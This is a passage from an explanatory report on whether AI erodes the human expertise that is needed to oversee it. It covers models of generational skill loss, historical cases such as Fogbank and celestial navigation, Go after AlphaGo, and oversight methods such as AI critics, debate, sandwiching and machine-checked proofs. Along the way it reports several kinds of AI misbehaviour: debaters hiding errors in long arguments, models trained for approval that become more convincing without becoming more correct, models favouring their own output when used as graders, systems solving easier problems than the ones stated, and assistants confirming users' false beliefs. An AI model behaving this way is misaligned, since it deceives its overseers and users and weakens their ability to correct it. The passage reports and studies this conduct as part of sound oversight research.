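The loss of small projects may matter most. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed some simple but tedious calculations done. The respondent learned a lot from them, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. AI could do those calculations today. A supervisor who gives them to AI saves time and probably never notices that a student has lost a chance to start in research. Cost also favors AI. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoctoral researcher and AI credits costing a twentieth as much.

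Not everyone expects the profession to shrink. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in a reply to the declaration on Proofs and Prompts that mathematical understanding has always changed with its tools. He says some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians could learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to spend less effort on being first to a result and more on understanding, judging and explaining what AI finds.

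That future depends on whether people can learn to judge proofs mainly by studying proofs they did not find. Mathematicians have always learned a great deal that way, but they have also spent years finding proofs themselves, and no profession has tried to train experts solely by having them study other people's work. Software can already check a formal proof line by line, so for oversight the uncertainty is more about judgement than correctness. Somebody still has to notice when a theorem does not quite state what its users need, or when an AI system has solved an easier problem than the one it was given.

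A mathematician who leaves academia may become an AI evaluator. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety. If a few per cent of those now having doubts made that move, the pool of specialist auditors could grow even as university mathematics shrank. But they would have trained before AI could do their exercises for them, an advantage the next group of students will not have.

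## Whether lost expertise compounds from one generation to the next

When a profession recruits fewer newcomers, the effect takes years to show. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, loses 3% of them a year and gains 30 entrants, so that its size stays the same. If recruitment halves to 15, its size after *t* years is:

members = 500 + 500 × 0.97^t

The group shrinks from 1,000 members to 985 after one year, about 869 after 10 and 733 after 25. The loss of 15 people in the first year is easy to miss. Membership eventually settles at 500, when 15 people leave and 15 join each year.

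The shortage of experienced people appears even later. Suppose instead that everyone works for about 33 years and needs 10 years to become an expert. The table shows what happens if recruitment halves and then recovers after 25 years.

| Years since recruitment halved | Members with under ten years' experience | Experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 150 | 700 | 850 |
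| 25 (recruitment recovers) | 150 | 475 | 625 |
| 35 | 300 | 350 | 650 |
| 58 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

For the first ten years after recruitment is cut, the number of experts stays the same, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time had joined before the cut. Recruitment returns to normal after 25 years, but at year 35 the profession has only half as many experts as it had before the cut. The number takes 33 years of normal recruitment to recover.

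Halving recruitment would be a much steeper drop than any researchers have measured so far. If recruitment fell by 13%, as young workers' employment did in the American payroll study, the profession in the first example would still have about 931 members after 25 years.

These losses are slow to reverse, but they do not compound on their own, because the profession settles at a new size. They compound only if each weaker generation teaches the next one less well. Economists and anthropologists have modelled several ways this could happen.

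### Learning from weaker experts

Much expertise is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn mainly by working beside someone who has it. A junior banker can look up how to fill in a financial model, but usually learns which model suits a deal, or which figure looks wrong, by working with a senior colleague.

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to this kind of learning when machines take over junior work. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs machines and more than one novice to carry out routine tasks. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts therefore train several successors each, the weakest train none, and average skill rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output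 grows in each generation by a factor of:

(novices per expert)^θ

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

Now suppose that machines take over some of the novices' tasks. Output rises immediately, partly because the machines do those tasks better. The top experts also need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker experts, who previously had no novices to work with and can now produce something. But these novices learn less than they would have from the top experts, and later pass on less. Every novice still has a job, so the loss would not appear in figures on entry-level employment.

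In Ide's numerical example, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, and θ is 0.5. Growth falls from about 30% per generation to about 10%. Output rises 68% when the new machines are adopted, but after three generations it is no higher than it would have been without them, and after four it is about 16% lower. The example illustrates how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

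Novices would gain from paying a top expert for a training place, but they have no money, and banks won't lend against a skill they cannot repossess. Novices can offer only cheap labour, which loses value when a machine does the same work. Top experts therefore automate without counting what the lost training places would have been worth to the next generation.

Automation can also speed up learning in the model. If machines save experts enough time, each expert can run more projects and take on more novices overall, even with fewer on each project. This happens only if the machines are much better than novices and supervising the remaining novices doesn't use up the time saved. A technology that creates new work for novices also helps, and automating tasks that novices learn nothing from does no harm. If experts have fewer novices, they may also teach each one better.

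Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, because junior hiring has fallen at firms that adopt it. But nobody has systematically tracked where the displaced juniors went. The best support for the mechanism comes from other settings. Ide cites a study of one large company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years.

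Even in the harmful case, skill in this model grows more slowly but does not fall, and it stops growing only if the average expert needs no more than one novice. Slower growth would matter for oversight mainly because AI is improving quickly. The model also assumes that people learn tacit knowledge only from other people. Ide accepts that AI might come to capture and teach such knowledge, which could help the novices who now end up with weaker mentors.

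### Whether training still pays

In Ide's model, novices always find someone to work for. In practice, employers may stop training people, since a trained employee can leave for a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms train juniors despite this risk because juniors earn them money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill a client $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

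Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when such a career survives. They compare what a fully trained person produces with what a novice produces who knows just enough to outperform AI:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person / output of a novice just better than AI

If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, the career is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training becomes shorter. *Training in the Age of AI* warns that, in that case, further advances in AI could end the career.

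Suppose a novice has to produce $100 of work an hour to beat AI, and a fully trained lawyer using AI produces $300. The ratio is 3, so the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $150 to beat it, and the lawyer's output rises only to $350, the ratio falls to about 2.3 and the career is no longer guaranteed to be safe. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between two effects of AI, one that shrinks the profit from training and one that increases it.

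A career that ends this way leaves nobody to train the next generation, so the loss would be far greater than in Ide's model. But AI could equally raise the value of trained people faster than it replaces beginners. The ratio also measures what employers earn, and an evaluator's most valuable work may be noticing one serious error in ten years. A firm that has never had such an error could conclude that training evaluators isn't worth the money.

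### Knowledge that nobody adds to

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether people will still make the effort to learn. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to know how bonds work and how much risk they can bear. People learn both through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge.

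An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes it less worthwhile for people to learn for themselves. Those who rely on it make better decisions with less effort, but they also add less to general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, learning becomes even less worthwhile, because people need general knowledge to make use of what they learn about their own situation. If people cut their effort sharply in response to good advice, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Making it easier to pool what people learn always reduces this risk.

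The first part of this process is visible on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the evidence strongly suggests that people now ask AI instead. This evidence covers only one site, and it does not establish that programmers know less or that the decline in sharing will cause further decline.

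*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the result depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, which now looks wrong for mathematics at least, where AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026. In a version of the model where Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate knowledge, some general knowledge survives the collapse. But if people no longer learn enough to use or judge what AI discovers, a growing stock of AI-made knowledge would do little to maintain the supply of evaluators.

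In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for assuming that each generation consists of identical people who all choose the same effort, with no older people living alongside them. In real professions, careers overlap for decades, and some members enjoy learning or teaching regardless of pay. Robbins argues that including such people would change the model's main results. They could at least slow a collapse, since a field would lose its knowledge only after the last of them had stopped teaching.

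The three economic models imply different warning signs. If Ide is right, the number of junior jobs may hold steady while fewer juniors work with the best people in the field. Garicano and Rayo's model implies shorter training and fewer training posts. In a knowledge collapse, individual decisions keep improving while people add less and less to their field's shared knowledge. Nobody has yet shown any of these losses compounding across generations.

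### How many learners a skill needs

The much older case of Tasmania led the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to a different model. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), Tasmanians had probably lost, or never developed, nets, fishing spears, boomerangs and warm clothing. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

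Henrich's explanation is that isolation left too few people to learn from. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The change in average skill per generation is:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
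- β is how much learners' results vary. More variation helps, because it makes an outstanding learner more likely.
- N is the number of learners who are in contact with each other, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the lopsided curve that Henrich uses to describe learners' results.

Average skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out. If α is seven times β, this happens with just over 615 learners, because ln N must equal 7 − 0.577. With 1,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.48β per generation, but with 500 it falls by about 0.21β. So halving the number of learners from 1,000 to 500 would turn a slow improvement into a slow decline.

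The threshold rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill. If α is five times β, about 83 learners are enough, but if α is nine times β, about 4,550 are needed. A shrinking group should therefore lose its hardest skills first and may keep improving at easy ones. Henrich points out that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the long isolation. The losses eventually stop when the remaining skills are simple enough for a group of that size to maintain.

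Archaeologists have criticised both the model and the example. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best person available. If people learn only from their parents, the number of learners makes no difference. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

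They also think the Tasmanian evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The only tools they accept that Tasmanians definitely stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had properly tested whether larger populations have more complex cultures, and only two supported the idea.

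Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people first learn from their parents and then copy anyone who does noticeably better. The original paper had already shown that adding some learning from parents slows the change in skill but does not change the threshold. They also argue that the relevant number is how many people share knowledge, which a census of one group does not measure, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed the effect of group size. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

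The evidence on population size is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* cites a count in which more than two thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a small profession will lose its skills.

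Trainee surgeons and lawyers compete to learn from the best, as Henrich's model assumes. Unlike his islanders, they also have textbooks and recordings, which should reduce α, and colleagues around the world, who make N much larger than the number in one hospital or country. The professions most at risk would be small, cut off from others by secrecy or licensing, and reliant on skills that nobody has written down.

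AI could also change α and β. A good AI tutor would lower α. But if learners all rely on the same assistant, they may make the same mistakes and try the same ideas, which would lower β. If β fell by a quarter and α stayed the same, the skill that needed 615 learners would need about 6,300. That figure is only what Henrich's formula implies, and nobody has measured α or β for any profession.

### Skills that organisations had to rebuild

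In more recent cases, organisations have needed skills they had let go. The first concerns an IT service firm whose accountants used software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines what happened when managers withdrew the software, which had seemed to work well. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients.

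The accountants' skill had faded without anyone noticing. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, found that as the firm relied more on automation, staff paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results. Workers and managers may both miss such a loss because the work still gets done. Checking the results matters most for oversight, and it weakened while the accountants were still responsible for those results. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, considers this the real danger, since giving up skills that nobody needs is part of the benefit of automation.

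Even so, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager in charge still thought the software highly beneficial and believed the team had merely become complacent. That is reasonable if such failures are rare and a firm can relearn the task. Frimpong (2026) argues more generally in *AI Debris* that switching off an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced, but relies partly on the same accounting case. The case shows that a team can lose a skill within one generation of staff, but not that the loss grows from one generation to the next.

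Nuclear weapons are a better test of that. The United States last tested one in 1992, so designers who started work later have never seen a new design succeed or fail. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers for their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The designers said their work depended on judgement they had acquired over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement could disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work. They noted that Britain took longer to build its first bomb than the wartime American project had, although British scientists had worked on that project.

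The American laboratories have since trained new designers with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They still assess the weapons every year and have not reported losing the ability to do so. But without a full test, outsiders have no direct way to tell whether the younger designers' judgement is as good as their predecessors'.

The United States lost the ability to make one weapon component, a classified material called Fogbank. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that officials had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Relearning the process cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by at least a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the material had depended on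 an impurity in an original ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so better records of the process as they understood it might not have been enough.

The US Navy's loss of celestial navigation was much easier to reverse. The Naval Academy cut back its teaching of the skill in the late 1990s, and by 2006 the Navy had ended its formal training, because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. As the danger of jamming and cyberattack became clearer, the Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy brought back basic lessons in 2015. By then, some officers had entered the service without learning the skill.

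But celestial navigation was in textbooks and almanacs, and merchant ship officers had kept learning it because international licensing rules required it. The Navy could also check a sextant reading against a satellite position, so its students could immediately see how large their errors were. Fogbank's makers had to rediscover something nobody had written down, for a product few people had ever made. The contrast supports Appiah's idea of keeping a small reserve of skilled people, provided someone decides to do so before the last of them retires.

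None of these losses kept growing after the organisation noticed it. That is encouraging, but researchers are more likely to learn about skills that an organisation noticed it had lost and then rebuilt than about skills that disappeared without anyone realising they were needed.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go show that a community can keep its expertise long after machines surpass it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. A generation of chess grandmasters has since grown up training with programs that none of them could beat.

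Professional Go players improved after AI overtook them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of moves had changed little for decades before this improvement. Players also began to make previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties had been.

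Some of this improvement may come from memorisation rather than better judgement. In a separate study of about 750,000 moves, Choi and colleagues found that the gains were largest early in the game, where players can learn the program's preferred sequences in advance. Still, a professional has to play without the program's help once the opponent leaves the memorised sequence. Younger players improved most, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were preventing newcomers from becoming experts.

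In terms of Henrich's model, game-playing programs reduced the skill lost in copying by giving every player a better teacher than any human. Players still had as much to do, because a professional's job is to play the game themselves. Spectators pay to watch people even though machines play better, but employers rarely have a similar reason to make programmers or radiologists work without AI.

Even in Go, some people lost interest. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". One retirement isn't evidence about the whole profession, but fields that attract people with the hope of being the best may have more trouble recruiting them once AI is better.

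Today's professionals understand the game better than those of 2015 did, but they are still weaker than the leading programs. When a professional and a program choose different moves, the program's move is usually better.

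## Whether oversight needs unaided human skill

Professional Go players got better after AlphaGo but still fell further behind the machines. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016. The next year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero beat the version Lee had faced in all 100 of their games. Similarly, people who have to catch a machine's mistakes can get better at their own work and still lose the ability to judge the machine's work, if the machine improves faster.

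### How fast AI improves and how fast people decline

The chess rating system gives a rough way to compare the two. It predicts a player's score against an opponent from the difference in their ratings, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(opponent's lead / 400))

Suppose a person and a machine start level, so the person can expect to score 50%. If the machine gains 200 points, the person's expected score falls to 24%. If the person then loses 20 points, it falls to 22%. If the machine gains 200 points a year, the person's loss only makes the score reach 22% about five weeks sooner.

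The ten-to-one ratio in this example is an assumption, because nobody has measured radiologists or programmers on the same scale as AI. But the available measurements also show AI improving much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), they found that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year.

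By comparison, average reading scores in OECD countries fell by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in ten years. People can lose skills faster than that within a career. If the Polish endoscopists lost skill, it happened within months, and automation bias can appear during a single experiment.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of how long those horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier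 for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon therefore doesn't mean a steady gain in ability.

A more serious objection is that METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check, and much real work does not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to examine the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Estimates based on METR's results were 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. Faisal gives the real-work figures as only about 16 and nine minutes.

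Other evidence suggests uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture and video, with human evaluators comparing AI agents' work to a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and on 15.8% by July 2026, so the professional still did better on more than four in five.

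Forecasts differ mostly over how soon AI will catch up on this less checkable work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason is an estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

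The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Even Erdil's date leaves little time for losses between generations to build up. If a profession halved its recruitment in 2026, and its members had 33-year careers that began with ten years of training, it would have about 9% fewer experts by 2040. So the overtaking view is probably right that AI's progress will do more than generational decline to put AI's best work beyond unaided experts. But people who oversee AI can have help.

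### Critics, debates and tests with non-experts

Such help would not meet the standard in the World Economic Forum article, which is that overseers should be able to do the job without AI. Gaube and colleagues are less strict, and describe three ways that oversight can reduce harm: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or combine their judgement with the AI's to outperform either alone. Only taking over clearly requires the ability to do the whole job without AI. A person can detect an error with much less skill, especially if something else points to it.

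An AI critic reads another model's answer and lists possible faults, and a person checks each one. This helps because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A programmer may read a function three times without noticing that it fails on an empty list, but can confirm the problem in seconds once a critic points it out.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI critics, which are models that look for bugs in computer code. The critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. In this experiment, people added little to finding bugs and helped more by rejecting false reports.

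Debate goes further, because a critic can be wrong or dishonest too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and defend different answers.
2. Each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument.
3. The dispute narrows until it turns on a claim the judge can check, such as whether a contract contains a particular clause.
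4. The judge picks a winner, and developers can use the verdict to train the model.

The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument.

Trials of debate with human judges have produced better results since 2022. That year, Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for two opposing answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue at length. Judges who could not see the text were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

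In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had strong opinions. People with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. Compared with a single adviser, debate improved accuracy by 10% overall, by 15.2% for judges with mainstream views and by 4.7% for sceptics, so it helped less for the group with more mistaken beliefs to correct. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges instructed to imitate people with such beliefs. A human judge may therefore be useful because they are independent of the AI, even when another AI would be more accurate.

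Another 2025 study, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gave people an AI assistant to help them check facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. This fits the experiments on pilots and radiologists, in which people given a machine's conclusion often stopped checking for themselves.

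Most of these debate experiments tested judges who lacked information rather than ability. A judge who cannot see a short story can still understand any sentence a debater quotes from it, but one who doesn't know quantum chemistry may not understand the disputed step however clearly the debaters present it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had a text the judges could not see, the judges did clearly better with debate than when they answered the question directly. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

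Engels and colleagues (2025) applied chess-style ratings to oversight, using only AI players. A weaker, trusted model oversaw a stronger one, which could then help oversee a still stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they predict that this kind of oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code. By the ordinary chess formula, a player 400 points behind scores about 9%. Assistance can therefore help a weaker overseer a lot in one kind of work and hardly at all in another.

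Researchers use a test called sandwiching to tell whether assistance has worked. Non-experts answer questions with help from a model that knows more than they do, and the researchers score the results against experts' answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues did this with exam questions and with long texts that people had too little time to read. People who could talk to an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it.

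Sandwiching needs experts who know the right answers. When AI does work that no expert can assess, researchers can no longer score the non-experts' answers, and have to assume that a method that worked on easier problems still works on harder ones. So even a method designed for non-experts depends on experts while it is being developed.

### What the judge still has to be able to do

A debate between AI advisers ends with one small claim, but the judge has to recognise that the verdict depends on it. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a new drug is safe to take with a common blood thinner, and they narrow the dispute to whether a trial excluded patients over 75. Almost anyone can look that up. But to see why the answer matters, the judge also needs to know that older patients are the most likely to take both drugs.

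A dishonest debater can also try to keep the dispute from narrowing. In early experiments with human debaters on physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a debater could hide an error in a long argument. The honest opponent could tell that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. To a judge, this looked much like a correct argument facing a weak objection. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed new rules in 2025 to reduce the problem, but they support them with a mathematical argument that relies on assumptions about how stable the debaters' arguments are.

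Judges therefore need enough knowledge to follow a dispute to its end, and the discipline to withhold a verdict when they cannot. They must also stay suspicious when the critic finds nothing or both debaters agree. A critic that usually finds the faults could make a reviewer less watchful, as the automated aid did to Skitka's students.

The tools can also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

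### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked proof is the best case for assisted oversight. Once a mathematician or an AI system has written a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a judge can use a sound proof checker to confirm that the proof is correct without trusting its author, even if the judge could never have found the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much human checking a proof checker can replace. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about 24 years to read the long version and about five weeks to read the short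 one. Lean's checker accepts both, so the short version is no more certain, but people have a better chance of learning from it.

People still have to check the theorem's statement. With Lean's main library, a person can state the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, but those lines rely on definitions that someone must understand. Formal languages also have conventions that can surprise a reader. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. If an author uses subtraction carelessly, the resulting statement can be provable and still mean something other than what the author intended.

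This has already caused confusion. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public list had marked as open. The proof was correct, but it took mathematicians who knew the subject to recognize that the statement was an easier version of the question and that a harder one was still open.

Software has the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had formally proved them correct. The bugs all came from assumptions outside the part that the proofs covered, such as an incomplete specification or a wrong belief about how the operating system behaves.

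Proof checking also only works if somebody can state precisely what counts as success. A programmer can specify that a sorting function must return the same items in ascending order, but nobody can specify a good treatment plan or a fair benefits decision as completely. Even in mathematics, people still have to understand a result after its proof has been verified, and the Fields medallists consider that understanding the point of the subject.

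### Where people still set the standard

When work has no formal specification, the final judge is usually a person who knows what good work looks like. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), the two leading models averaged 65%.

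In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

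The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most important result for oversight, because AI companies increasingly use AI systems as raters. If Epoch had used the models to grade the work, it could have concluded that they already matched its staff. Using a different company's model as the judge might help, but models trained on similar material may share these preferences.

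METR found similar results when it tested models' judgement. It asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This human advantage could be brief. The leading score in Epoch's tests rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Both organisations used only a few such tasks, and their staff were judging work in a field they know unusually well.

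Ordinary users are much less reliable judges. Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was disempowering people, for example by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. But users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average.

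Among users who had visibly acted on what Claude told them, approval fell below average when they had adopted its values or sent a message it had written and then showed regret. Approval stayed high among those who had adopted a false belief. People can apparently recognise some bad advice once they have felt its effects, but someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to rate the answer poorly. The ratings come only from people who chose to leave them, and they concern personal conversations more than professional work.

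In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave paid evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. The training made errors harder to see, which supports one link in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear. But the evaluators had not become less able, and they might have caught many of the errors with a critic or another hour.

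### Which skills assistance replaces

Assistance makes some losses of human skill much less harmful. Suppose a critic catches 90 of every 100 serious errors and a reviewer catches half of the remaining ten, so that five get through. If the reviewer's skill fades until they catch only a quarter, 7.5 get through. Without the critic, the same loss of skill would raise the number of missed errors from 50 to 75.

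But the calculation holds only if the reviewer catches the errors the critic missed as often as any others. Those errors are probably harder than average, and a critic built on the same model as the system it checks may miss exactly the errors that system tends to make. If the reviewer catches only one of those ten errors, nine get through, almost as many as with no reviewer. An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch what the critic misses by planting known errors and recording which ones each catches.

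AI assistance most completely replaces the skills of reading every line, confirming each step and searching a long record for a known kind of fault. Writing a basic data structure from memory, an ability Malouf lost, is another such skill, because a reviewer can now get the code from an AI system and have another program test it. People who cannot do this work unaided may still be good overseers, contrary to the World Economic Forum's test. But those who must take over when the AI fails, such as some pilots and emergency doctors, still need the whole skill.

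Other skills become scarcer because each AI system produces more work that needs them. People have to state what the system should achieve, notice when a result answers an easier question, decide whether a research plan is worth following, and choose between two plausible machine arguments. Experts have usually learned these skills over years of the routine work that AI assistance now replaces. The mathematicians who spotted the easier version of Erdős's question knew from experience which conditions made the problem hard.

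Fields will need very different numbers of such people. A few mathematicians can check the statement of a theorem once for everyone who will ever use it. A hospital has to judge each patient's case separately, and a critic that misses something in one case is little help with the next. With assistance, mathematics could therefore need only a small group of expert checkers, while medicine would still need a large one in every country.

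## Training and institutional responses, and the evidence for each

A field that still needs many skilled evaluators has to keep them skilled while AI does more of their work. Employers, schools and governments could do this in several ways. Researchers have tested many of these methods in aviation, medicine or psychology laboratories, but hardly any on people who oversee AI agents.

### Regular practice without the machine

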